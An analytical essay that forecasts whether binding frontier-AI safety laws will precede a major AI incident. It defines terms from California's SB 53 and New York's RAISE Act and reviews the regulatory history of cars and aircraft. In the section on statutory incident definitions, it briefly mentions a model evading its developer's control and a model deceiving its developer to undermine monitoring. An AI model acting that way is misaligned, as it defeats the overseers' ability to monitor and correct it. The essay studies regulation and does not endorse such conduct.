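# Will binding AI safety standards come before or after a major incident? A forecast from the history of other technologies

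## What is being forecast, and what counts as a standard or an incident

The forecast is about whether binding safety standards for frontier AI will come before or after a major incident. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some governments have started to pass laws about the safety of these models. Researchers, legislators and several of the companies that build the models have warned that one of them could contribute to a disaster.

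The history of older technologies gives some reason to expect the incident first. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, called the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents" and pointed to aviation, cars, nuclear energy and pipelines. He explained this pattern by what regulators learn from accidents. The weak points of a complex technology are hard to find in advance, and manufacturers often keep its workings secret, so a regulator may first get a clear view of how it works from an accident investigation. Lupo thought it plausible that AI would follow the same course. But he took his examples from industries with famous accidents, so they cannot show how often a law came first.

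The answer depends on which laws count as safety standards and how much harm counts as a major incident. SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026. Suppose that in 2028 an attacker uses a frontier model to make a pathogen that kills 300 people, and that in 2030 Congress forbids companies to release new models without a permit. If SB 53 counts as a safety standard, the standard came two years before the disaster, but if only a permit system counts, it came two years after. Similarly, if one death is enough to count as a major incident, the answer depends on whether a model had already contributed to a death by the end of 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

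### Four dates and three lags

Four dates describe the regulatory history of any technology: when it is deployed, when it first causes serious harm, when a law is enacted, and when an authority can enforce the law's requirements.

Deployment is the easiest term to define. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. But companies also use models internally before releasing them, so a model could seriously harm outsiders before it is deployed, whereas a car rarely does so before it leaves the factory.

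People may learn of a harm years after it happens. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American researchers left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades. The public learned of the study in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, about four decades after the study began. The disclosure is the better starting point for measuring how fast legislators act, because they cannot respond to a harm they do not know about. The date of the harm is the right one to use when deciding whether the harm or the law came first.

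A law can be enacted a year or more before it can be enforced. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York first signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, on 19 December 2025, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, but its requirements cannot be enforced until they take effect on 1 January 2027.

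There are three lags between these dates. The regulatory lag is the time from deployment to the first binding safety standard, and it ends only when the standard is enforceable. The incident-to-law lag is the time from a disaster to the enactment of a law that responds to it. The law-to-standard lag is the time from enactment until an authority can enforce the law's safety requirements. For SB 53, the law-to-standard lag was three months, counted from Governor Gavin Newsom's signature on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). For the RAISE Act, it is nine months if counted from the final text and just over a year if counted from the first signature.

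A law can pass soon after an incident and still take years to put its standards into effect. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, but the act phased in its best-known requirement, double hulls for oil tankers, over many years. When a law comes before any disaster, there is no lag between incident and law to measure, so an average of those lags describes only the technologies that had a disaster first.

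### A ladder of rules

Safety rules can be sorted into four levels of strength. The weakest is the voluntary pledge, which a company may drop without legal consequence. The second is the disclosure duty, which legally requires a company to publish safety plans or report incidents but does not require any level of safety. The third is required testing or a set safety level. For example, a car must stop within a certain distance, or a developer must run specified tests and fix the faults they reveal. The strongest is release approval, under which a company may not release a product, such as a prescription drug, until a public authority permits it.

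In practice, a set safety level and release approval differ in who has to act first. Under a set level, the company can sell its product and the authority must find any violation, whereas release approval keeps the product off the market until the authority approves it.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin describes as a stricter version of the later SB 53, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 followed a year later, with the disclosure, reporting and transparency duties that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) sets out. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation, which would make disclosure a step toward stricter rules. California could equally stop at disclosure, since legislators can point to the law they have already passed when voters ask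 for more.

Some laws do not fit exactly on one rung. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it has published, and the state can seek a fine if the developer does not. That goes beyond disclosure, but disclosure remains the best fit because the company still chooses the level of safety. The RAISE Act has a provision that resembles release approval but is a form of registration. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file with a state office, but no official has to find the model safe first. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the act, the statement must identify the developer's owners, addresses and contact people. The developer also pays a share of the office's costs.

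### What makes a rule binding

A binding safety standard is a legal requirement about the safety of a product or its development, backed by penalties or by a power to stop the product's sale or use. Whether a rule qualifies depends on whom it binds, what happens to someone who breaks it, and who enforces it.

SB 53 counts as a binding standard. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the state's attorney general can sue to collect fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law is binding even if fines that small don't change the behavior of companies with revenue in the billions. A forecast about federal law alone would leave out California and New York, which Axios described as setting de facto rules for American frontier AI companies while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones.

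Two cases are harder to classify. The first is "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump published on 29 September 2026 and which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) described the enforcement as unclear.

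The accord identifies who has promised what, but it is a voluntary pledge because it has neither a legal penalty nor an enforcer. The argument for counting it anyway is that the companies signed in public while pressure for safeguards was growing, so a company that broke its word would risk its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill. Trump told reporters that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. But no court can enforce a moral obligation, and Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit AI development, which weakens any threat behind the signatures. He suggested an oversight committee of about ten people but didn't mention any power to fine or stop anyone. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

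The commitment might become binding. According to the text, it may make sense over time "to codify these steps into laws and regulations." California law would also require a company to keep the promise of an outside audit if the company copied that promise into its published framework under SB 53.

Ordinary liability law is the other hard case, and it falls outside the definition. It is binding, since a person injured by a product can often sue the maker for negligence or for selling a defective product, and courts enforce the judgments. The damages can far exceed any fine under SB 53. Both state laws leave existing remedies intact, although the New York law creates no new right for private parties to sue over violations. But general liability sets no requirement that anyone can check in advance, because a court decides after the harm whether the maker took enough care. It also applied,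 in some form, to cars, aircraft and drugs from the start, so counting it as a safety standard would make the regulatory lag close to zero for almost every technology and leave nothing to forecast. A statute that imposed a specific duty of care on AI developers, and let an attorney general sue before any injury occurred, would fall inside the definition.

### How large an incident

By default, a major incident is a harmful event with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to which the technology materially contributed. These thresholds simplify those in the American laws. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that either kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. Because the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, an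 event with 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries would meet the statutory casualty threshold but not the default one.

The statute is narrower in other respects. The harm must arise in one of three ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. If a model's wrong dosage advice killed 60 patients, that would be a major incident under the default definition but probably not a catastrophe under California's. The statute also excludes any fall in the value of shares and lawful activity by the federal government, which would include much military use.

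New York's RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act uses California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The death threshold fell from 100 to about 50 within a few months to make the two states' laws consistent, and nothing about the technology favors either number.

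Both laws also use a lower threshold, the "critical safety incident", for what developers must report. Loss of control of a model qualifies if it injures one person. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, also qualifies if it leads to an injury. A model's deception of its developer to undermine monitoring can qualify even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

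European and international definitions set thresholds below 50 deaths. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment also qualify. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, grades events by severity in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident, while an "AI incident" requires some actual harm. One death is enough for a "serious AI incident", and an "AI disaster" disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Lupo used the widest definition, which also counts near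 misses as incidents.

| Source | Term | Least personal harm that qualifies | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Material contribution, by one of three routes |
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | Critical safety incident | One injury; none in the case of deception | Depends on the type of incident |
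| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death or serious harm to health | Direct or indirect |
| OECD | AI disaster | No number; disruption of a community or society | Direct or indirect |
| OECD | AI incident | One injury | Direct or indirect |
| Lupo | AI incident | None; a near miss is enough | AI caused or nearly caused harm |

Under the widest definition of an incident, incidents have already come before binding standards. One repository that Lupo examined held 871 incidents and controversies from 2019 to 2022, drawn from media coverage of AI, algorithms and automation. California, New York and the EU had not yet passed their AI safety laws at that time.

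Even with a numerical threshold, people can dispute whether an event meets it. About 30 people died within three months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, and the World Health Organization's estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths is contested. If only early deaths count, the worst accident in the history of nuclear power would fall short of the 50-death threshold, though it would still meet the threshold for the cost of damage.

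Defining a major incident as one that changes policy would avoid the counting, but it would also make the forecast circular, because only incidents that had led to a response would qualify. Activists and scholars of protest call this kind of incident a "trigger event", a highly publicised shock that reveals a problem to the public. AI Impacts lists Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, among its warning signs. The harm was too small to measure, but the accident reinforced safety rules that were already tightening.

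### Cause, tool or bystander

The word "contributed" is harder to interpret than the numbers. Suppose a hospital network fails and patients die. If an AI agent broke into the network on its own, AI was the cause. If a criminal gang directed a model to find the weakness and write the attack code, AI was a tool, and the size of its contribution depends on how well the gang could have carried out the attack without it. If the gang used a chatbot only to translate the ransom note, AI did not contribute to the deaths, though headlines may well mention it.

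The two American laws require a material contribution but do not define the phrase. They exclude information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, which is a rough test of whether the harm would have happened anyway. The gang's attack would probably fall outside SB 53 however much damage it did, because humans supervised it throughout. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. The European wording, "directly or indirectly", covers many more of the cases where AI is a tool.

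Accident researchers have long had the same difficulty. Lupo describes the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard has holes, such as a tired pilot, a badly matched crew or too few staff in the control centre. An accident happens when the holes line up, so no single safeguard is the cause. People can also come to blame something different for the same kinds of accident. Until the 1960s, American road safety policy concentrated on better roads, better-educated drivers and traffic rules. The later "crashworthiness" approach accepted that some crashes were unavoidable and made manufacturers responsible for protecting the people inside.

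A comparison across technologies has to use the same rule for attributing harm to each one. The 50,000 deaths a year on American roads in the mid-1960s included people killed by drunk and careless drivers. A count of AI deaths that left out every case of human misuse would apply a much narrower test to AI than to cars.

An incident may contribute to restrictions on a technology that did not cause it. Mad cow disease came from cattle feed and had no connection with genetic modification, yet AI Impacts includes it among the events behind Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, after opposition to them rose by double digits in many countries between 1996 and 1999. How much the disease contributed to that rise is uncertain, because Dolly the sheep was cloned in the same years and AI Impacts warns that it did not check all its sources thoroughly.

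### Terms for reasoning from past cases

A forecaster can get a starting estimate from a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. For frontier AI, this might include cars, aircraft, drugs and chemicals, or only digital technologies, or only technologies that experts feared in advance. The choice can decide the result. For example, if someone compiled the list by looking for disasters, disaster will appear to come before standards every time.

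The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in the reference class. If seven of ten hypothetical technologies had a major incident before their first binding standard, the base rate for that order would be 70 percent. A forecaster starts from the base rate, then raises or lowers the estimate based on what is known about AI in particular.

Forecasters also account for time that has already passed by using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. One example is the yearly risk of death among people who are still alive, which is low at 30 and high at 90. The hazard rate for a new safety law might jump in the months after a disaster and fall as attention fades. Frontier AI has one hazard rate for a major incident and another for each rung of the ladder, and the forecast is about which event happens first.

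A case is right-censored when the event has not happened by the time observation ends. Frontier AI is an example, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and four years later the United States has no release approval for AI models. The regulatory lag for that rung is therefore at least four years. Leaving such cases out of an average would make the typical lag look too short, because it would exclude technologies that governments have been slow to regulate. Recording AI's lag as exactly four years would also understate the average, though by less.

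## Cars and aircraft: from first deaths to federal rules

Americans could buy a car by 1896, seven years before the Wright brothers first flew. Yet the first federal safety rules for aircraft took effect on 31 December 1926, and the first for cars did not take effect until 1 January 1968. By then motor vehicles had killed almost 1.6 million people in the United States, based on the sum of the yearly totals in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Aircraft were less deadly, but Congress regulated them 41 years earlier, so the death toll alone cannot explain the timing.

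### The red flag

Britain regulated self-propelled road vehicles when there were still very few of them. In 1834 Walter Hancock's steam coach was carrying passengers around London at 15 to 20 miles per hour, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. Parliament's first speed law for such vehicles, the Locomotive Act of 1861, set limits of 10 miles per hour on the open road and 5 in towns. The Locomotive Act of 1865 cut these to 4 and 2, and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead of the vehicle with a red flag.

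According to Solicitors Journal, Members of Parliament based these laws on conjecture that the engines would go fast, endanger the public and frighten horses, whereas the later Road Traffic Acts responded to actual deaths. But there had been some evidence of danger. A steam carriage's boiler exploded near Glasgow in 1834 and killed several people. Businesses that feared being replaced also lobbied hard for strict rules, Emilio Kyprianou writes in an Open University law blog.

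When petrol cars arrived from France and Germany in the early 1890s, British law treated them as road locomotives, which made them almost useless. Parliament abolished the flag requirement and raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour in November 1896. Vermont passed a similar flag law in 1894 and repealed it two years later. In both places a binding rule came before mass use, but legislators withdrew it once people wanted cars, before cars were killing thousands a year. The flag rule also restricted only driving and did nothing to make the vehicle itself safer in a crash.

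### American road deaths before 1966

On 13 September 1899 an electric taxi struck Henry Bliss in Manhattan. He died the next day, the first American known to have been killed by a car, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*. Americans had registered about 198,000 motor vehicles in 1908, when Ford put the Model T on sale, and 9.2 million by 1920.

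| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36 | 36.0 | 8,000 vehicles registered |
| 1908 | 751 | 40.6 | Model T goes on sale |
| 1924 | 18,400 | 17.6 | First national conference on road safety |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 11.4 | Highest toll before wartime rationing |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.9 | Lowest death rate up to that time |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 | Congress passes the federal safety law |
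| 1968 | 53,763 | 5.3 | First federal standards take effect |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.4 | Highest toll on record |

States began to regulate drivers and equipment early. Connecticut set speed limits in 1901, Massachusetts and Missouri began to license drivers in 1903, and New York's motor vehicle law of 1904 required good brakes, lamps and a horn or bell. New York's brake rule was loosely worded but binding, so a forecaster who counts California's SB 53 as a binding AI safety standard also has to count the New York law as one for cars.

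Strict laws were slow to follow these early ones. In 1946, President Harry Truman complained to a conference that anyone in Missouri could buy a driver's license for 25 cents at the corner drug store (Weingroff, *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*). As a senator, Truman had sponsored a bill to set federal requirements for drivers, but it failed in the House of Representatives, where members were concerned about the states' right to control their own highways.

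### Why so many deaths produced no trigger

In the mid-1950s about 100 Americans died on the roads every day, most of them in crashes that killed one or two people. The deadliest road crash in American history, at Chualar, California, in 1963, killed 32 farm workers when a train hit their makeshift bus, so none reached the default threshold of 50 deaths for a major incident. In 1947 Truman said that if the previous year's 33,500 deaths had happened at one time in one community, "the whole world would have been profoundly shocked."

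Governments could act quickly when a car killed many people at once. In 1955 a car flew into the crowd at the Le Mans race, killing more than 80 people, and several European governments soon banned or suspended motor racing. Ordinary driving killed 36,688 Americans that same year, but Congress set no rules for how companies built cars.

The statistics also gave officials a reason for patience. Deaths per 100 million miles fell almost 90 percent, from 45 in 1909 to 4.9 in 1961. Ralph Nader, a lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry in November 1965, called this progress an illusion because the death rate per 100,000 people had barely changed, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. The National Safety Council, the private organisation that compiled the national figures, replied that deaths per mile measured exposure to danger and that experts had found no better method.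 The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) sets out both positions. They are compatible, because each mile of driving had become much safer but Americans were driving many more miles.

The death rate per mile seems to have mattered more to the timing of the law. It rose in 1962 for the first time in years, and by 1966 it was higher than at any time since 1957. Annual deaths rose by 40 percent between 1961 and 1966. Howard Pyle, the council's president, said of the 1962 figures that the country was at "a critical turning point in traffic safety." Officials who had trusted existing programs to reduce the danger could no longer point to a falling rate.

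### How blame on drivers protected the car

From the 1920s, safety campaigns relied on "the three E's" of enforcement, education and engineering. In Nader's account, enforcement and education targeted the motorist and engineering targeted the highway, so nobody was responsible for the vehicle. John Gordon, the president of General Motors, defended the three E's at a safety congress in 1961, where he called the case for federal regulation of vehicle design "wholly unrealistic" and a threat to a balanced approach.

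The belief that drivers caused crashes delayed vehicle rules. If bad driving was the problem, the remedies were licensing, policing and driving lessons, which were all state responsibilities, so Congress had no obvious role. The belief also shaped the evidence. Police reports recorded traffic violations, which made nearly every crash look like a driver's mistake. The National Safety Council did not separate crashes by make and model, according to Nader, and insurers kept what they knew about dangerous designs confidential. Legislators therefore had little evidence to show that a particular car was killing people.

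The available evidence contradicted this. The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency of the time, found that an almost entirely different group of drivers crashed each year. Removing the repeat offenders would have had almost no effect on the next year's total.

Engineers also knew how to protect people when drivers made mistakes. In 1942, Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an air crash in the First World War, published a study of people who lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He showed that the body can survive great force if something spreads the impact over distance and area. Researchers at Cornell applied the idea to the "second collision", when an occupant hits the inside of the car. Cornell's aeronautical laboratory built prototype safety cars in 1957 and 1961 with money from the insurer Liberty Mutual, and the later one had 24 major design features. So the technical basis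 for a vehicle standard existed about a decade before the law.

Manufacturers answered that customers would not pay for safety. Ford had advertised safety features on its 1956 models and sold fewer cars than Chevrolet, which led to the industry saying "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars." *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) repeats the story that the 1956 Fords did not sell. Nader disputed it, noting that Ford had also trailed Chevrolet in other years and that figures Ford released in 1957 showed the safety options had attracted buyers. The industry's conclusion was weakly supported, but companies acted on it and dropped safety from their advertising.

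Some of Nader's attack was unfair. The National Safety Council pointed to vehicle design recommendations from as early as 1924, and said the car and related industries supplied about 6 percent of its income. It also objected that Nader ignored whether people would wear seat belts. This was a strong point, because only 12.5 percent of occupants wore them in 1984, 16 years after belts became compulsory equipment.

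### From the hearings to the first standards

Congress tried weaker measures first. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that set safety requirements only for cars the federal government bought. Its sponsor, Representative Kenneth Roberts, had won large House majorities for the bill in 1959 and 1962, and Nader blamed the industry for blocking it in the Senate. The standards covered 17 features, including padded dashboards and anchorages for seat belts. According to Nader, officials let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers, and largely approved options the companies already sold. In 1965 Congress asked the states to adopt highway safety programs but set no penalty for refusing. A year later, a House committee reported "no real progress."

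Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety on 22 March 1965. His subcommittee held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses over the next year, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). General Motors had hired private detectives to look for damaging material on Nader, whose book opened with a chapter on the dangers of the company's Corvair. The detectives questioned his acquaintances about his private life and followed him into a Senate office building. At the last hearing, on 22 March 1966, the company's president, James Roche, apologized on national television.

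A law was probably coming even without this scandal, which people often describe as its cause. Johnson had announced in January that he intended to propose highway safety legislation, and he sent his bill to Congress on 2 March, a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation. The scandal mainly made the law stronger. Jerome Sonosky, the subcommittee's chief counsel, predicted this when he learned that men had followed Nader, telling Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress describes the final act as much more stringent than the administration's first draft.

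The industry at first opposed any bill, then asked for voluntary federal powers with the states in charge of standards. By the House hearings it accepted mandatory standards but still wanted a large role for a state commission. One advantage of federal rules for manufacturers was that they would avoid what Johnson called "50 different standards for 50 different states." The final act barred states from setting conflicting standards. No member of either chamber voted against the motor vehicle bill, and Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966, less than 18 months after the first hearing.

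The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required a first set of standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after it was signed. Regulators could move this fast because the act told them to start from existing standards, such as those of the Society of Automotive Engineers, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. A violation could cost $1,000, and a related series of violations up to $400,000. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Bid By U.S. To Cut Road Toll*, manufacturers protested loudly but were building most of the changes into their 1968 cars by October 1967, when the government proposed 47 more standards. The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968 (The Auto Channel, 2016), just under 16 months after the act was signed.

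The system is on the third rung of the ladder of rules, and manufacturers certify their own cars. Because the standards covered only new cars, the cars on the road improved slowly, as drivers replaced old ones. Deaths kept rising until 1972, although the rate per mile fell.

### The airbag rule: 29 years from proposal to mandate

The first standards came quickly because they mostly adopted existing practice, but a rule that required something new took far longer. John Hetrick, an engineering technician in Pennsylvania, patented a "safety cushion assembly" in 1953 and sent sketches to the big three American manufacturers, who never replied, according to History.com's *Federal legislation makes airbags mandatory*. Sixteen years later, the Department of Transportation proposed to require protection that worked without the occupant doing anything.

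By 1983 the requirement had gone through about 60 official notices. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, set out the history for the Supreme Court:

- In July 1969 the department proposed automatic protection, and by 1972 it had set a deadline of August 1975 for all front seats. Until then a manufacturer could instead fit an "ignition interlock", which stopped the car from starting unless the belts were fastened.
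- Most manufacturers chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress prohibited any standard that relied on it.
- In 1976 Secretary of Transportation William Coleman found automatic protection feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected public resistance. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars.
- In 1977 his successor, Brock Adams, cancelled the trial and imposed a new rule, to be phased in for model years 1982 to 1984.
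- In 1981 the Reagan administration reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, first delayed the rule and then rescinded it.

The 1977 rule had allowed manufacturers to choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. Regulators had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 the industry planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The regulators therefore concluded that the rule would achieve little. The Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate because, if detachable belts were the problem, the regulators should at least have considered requiring airbags alone.

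In 1984 the Department of Transportation issued another rule, with a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to a Department of Justice brief. This rule again let manufacturers use automatic belts. Congress required airbags in 1991, after buyers had begun to want them and some companies had made them standard. *49 CFR Part 571*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, gives the deadlines as model year 1998 for cars and 1999 for light trucks. The mandate was complete on 1 September 1998, 29 years after the first proposal.

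In 1977 the agency had estimated that automatic protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. That was probably too high for the mixture of devices that manufacturers would have installed, but even a much smaller benefit would mean that many thousands of people died because of the delay. The 1966 act had already given the department the power to set the standard, so no new law was needed. The delay came from court cases, changes of administration and the public's dislike of the interlock.

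### Aircraft: early deaths and early rules

The first passenger to die in an airplane crash was Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, who was flying with Orville Wright at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 17 September 1908. Aircraft were still dangerous when people began to use them commercially. The Post Office began to fly mail in 1918, and more than 30 of its pilots died over the next nine years. Barnstormers, who toured the country giving stunt shows and cheap rides in war-surplus planes, also had frequent accidents.

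European governments regulated aviation first. When Britain allowed civilian flying again in the spring of 1919, its rules already required licensed pilots, and certificates of airworthiness for planes that carried paying passengers. The first daily service between London and Paris began that August, so the standards came before regular commercial flights. In October 1919 the Paris Convention set common rules for international flying. Britain passed a fuller Air Navigation Act in 1920, and the Soviet Union adopted its own rules in 1921. Governments had just fought a war with aircraft, and besides safety they wanted control over who crossed their borders. The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it.

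American aviation regulation began with the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926. It let the Secretary of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft as fit to fly and investigate accidents. These powers applied to flights between states, and state law governed some local flying. *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011) found that the secretary's duties were almost the same as those of today's regulator, although the rules had grown to more than 3,600 pages.

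Airworthiness certificates amount to release approval. A manufacturer could build and advertise a plane without one, but an airline could not legally fly it between states until an official had found it fit. The first federal aviation law therefore included the strongest kind of rule, and the United States still has no comparable rule for cars.

### Why the aviation industry asked for rules

Coolidge signed the act at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Another FAA history, *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, says that people with commercial interests in flying feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots. One reckless barnstormer could scare customers away from every airline, and a careful company had no easy way to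 prove that its planes were safer. Federal certification would help solve both problems.

Car manufacturers had no such difficulty. Registrations rose from 198,000 in 1908 to 26.7 million in 1929 without federal safety standards. Most motorists also considered themselves good drivers and expected accidents to happen to other people, while airline passengers knew they could do nothing to avoid a crash.

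The airlines also wanted more than safety rules. The Act, reproduced in the Eno Center for Transportation's *1926 Air Commerce Act* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce a duty "to foster air commerce", to encourage airports and airways, and to recommend weather services. The government would set up and run navigation aids that airlines could not easily finance themselves. An industry has more reason to welcome regulation that comes with public investment than regulation that brings only fines and inspections, so the history does not show that fear of accidents alone would have won the airlines' support.

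Opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted the states to regulate flying, as they did driving. A political crisis helped overcome them. After the Navy airship Shenandoah broke up in September 1925 and killed 14 people, Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused the military leadership of negligence. Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation policy, and its report favored federal regulation of civil flying. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs credits Coolidge's often overlooked political skill for the law that followed. The deaths thus contributed to the law's timing, but the airship was military and the law regulated commercial planes.

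### The crashes before the laws of 1938 and 1958

Later aviation laws followed crashes more closely than the 1926 act did. In May 1935 an airliner ran low on fuel in bad weather and crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, which had grown out of the 1926 act, investigated and blamed the airline. A Senate committee blamed the bureau, which ran the navigation aids on the route and had in effect investigated itself. More fatal airline crashes followed in the winter of 1936 to 1937.

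Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act in June 1938, three years after Cutting's death. The act moved regulation to an independent authority and gave accident investigation to a separate safety board. It also regulated fares and routes, which the airlines wanted because competition was hurting them. As in 1926, the industry had commercial reasons to support a law that also dealt with safety.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7, left Los Angeles three minutes apart. They collided over the Grand Canyon at about 21,000 feet, killing all 128 people aboard. The planes were outside the airspace where controllers kept aircraft apart, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. No airline accident had killed so many people before, but the toll was only about a quarter higher than the number of Americans killed on the roads on an average day that year.

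Congress provided more money for air traffic control and in 1957 created a temporary board to modernize it. A White House adviser, Edward Curtis, had already recommended a permanent independent agency. Then two more collisions, both between an airliner and a military jet, killed 49 people near Las Vegas in April 1958 and 12 over Maryland in May. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the Maryland crash, and President Dwight Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, today's FAA, and gave it authority over civil and military use of the airspace.

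This act became law almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision but only three months after the Maryland one. The longer lag is the better measure because the first collision revealed the problem and started the reforms. The bill moved quickly in 1958 because much of the preparatory work was already done. Measuring from the last crash before each law would make legislators look faster than they are.

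Flying later became far safer, though estimates of the improvement differ widely. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) says the risk of a fatal crash in the United States and Canada fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years, and credits regulation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003) gives a lower 1959 risk for scheduled airlines, 2.557 fatal accidents per million departures, or about 1 in 390,000. The 1 in 25,000 figure may cover only the new passenger jets. Starting from the Census figure, the improvement is about 75-fold rather than more than 1,000-fold, and better engines and navigation must account for part of it.

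### The lags from two starting points

For cars, first use means the first regular American sales in 1896, and mass use means the launch of the Model T in October 1908. For aircraft, first use means the Wright brothers' flight of December 1903. Commercial use is harder to date. The first scheduled commercial flight took off in 1914, according to Lesley Kennedy on History.com, but the Florida airline that flew it lasted only about four months. Western Air Express became one of the first American airlines to offer regular passenger service on 23 May 1926, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). That was three days after Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act.

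| Binding rule | In force | Lag from first use | Lag from mass or commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: New York brake and lamp rules | 1904 | 8 years | None; 4 years before the Model T |
| Cars: first federal standards | January 1968 | 72 years | 59 years |
| Cars: full airbag mandate | September 1998 | 102 years | 90 years |
| Aircraft: British airworthiness and pilot rules | Spring 1919 | 15 years | None; months before the London to Paris service |
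| Aircraft: first US federal rules | December 1926 | 23 years | 13 years from 1914; 7 months from May 1926 |

The American aviation lag is either 23 years or 7 months, depending on the starting point. The starting point hardly matters for federal car standards, which took about 60 years or more from either date. The choice of rule matters much more for cars, because New York's brake law came 64 years before the federal standards. Cars are therefore a precedent for slow regulation only if the forecast is about national design standards, and a forecaster who uses them has to ask whether that is also what the AI forecast is about.

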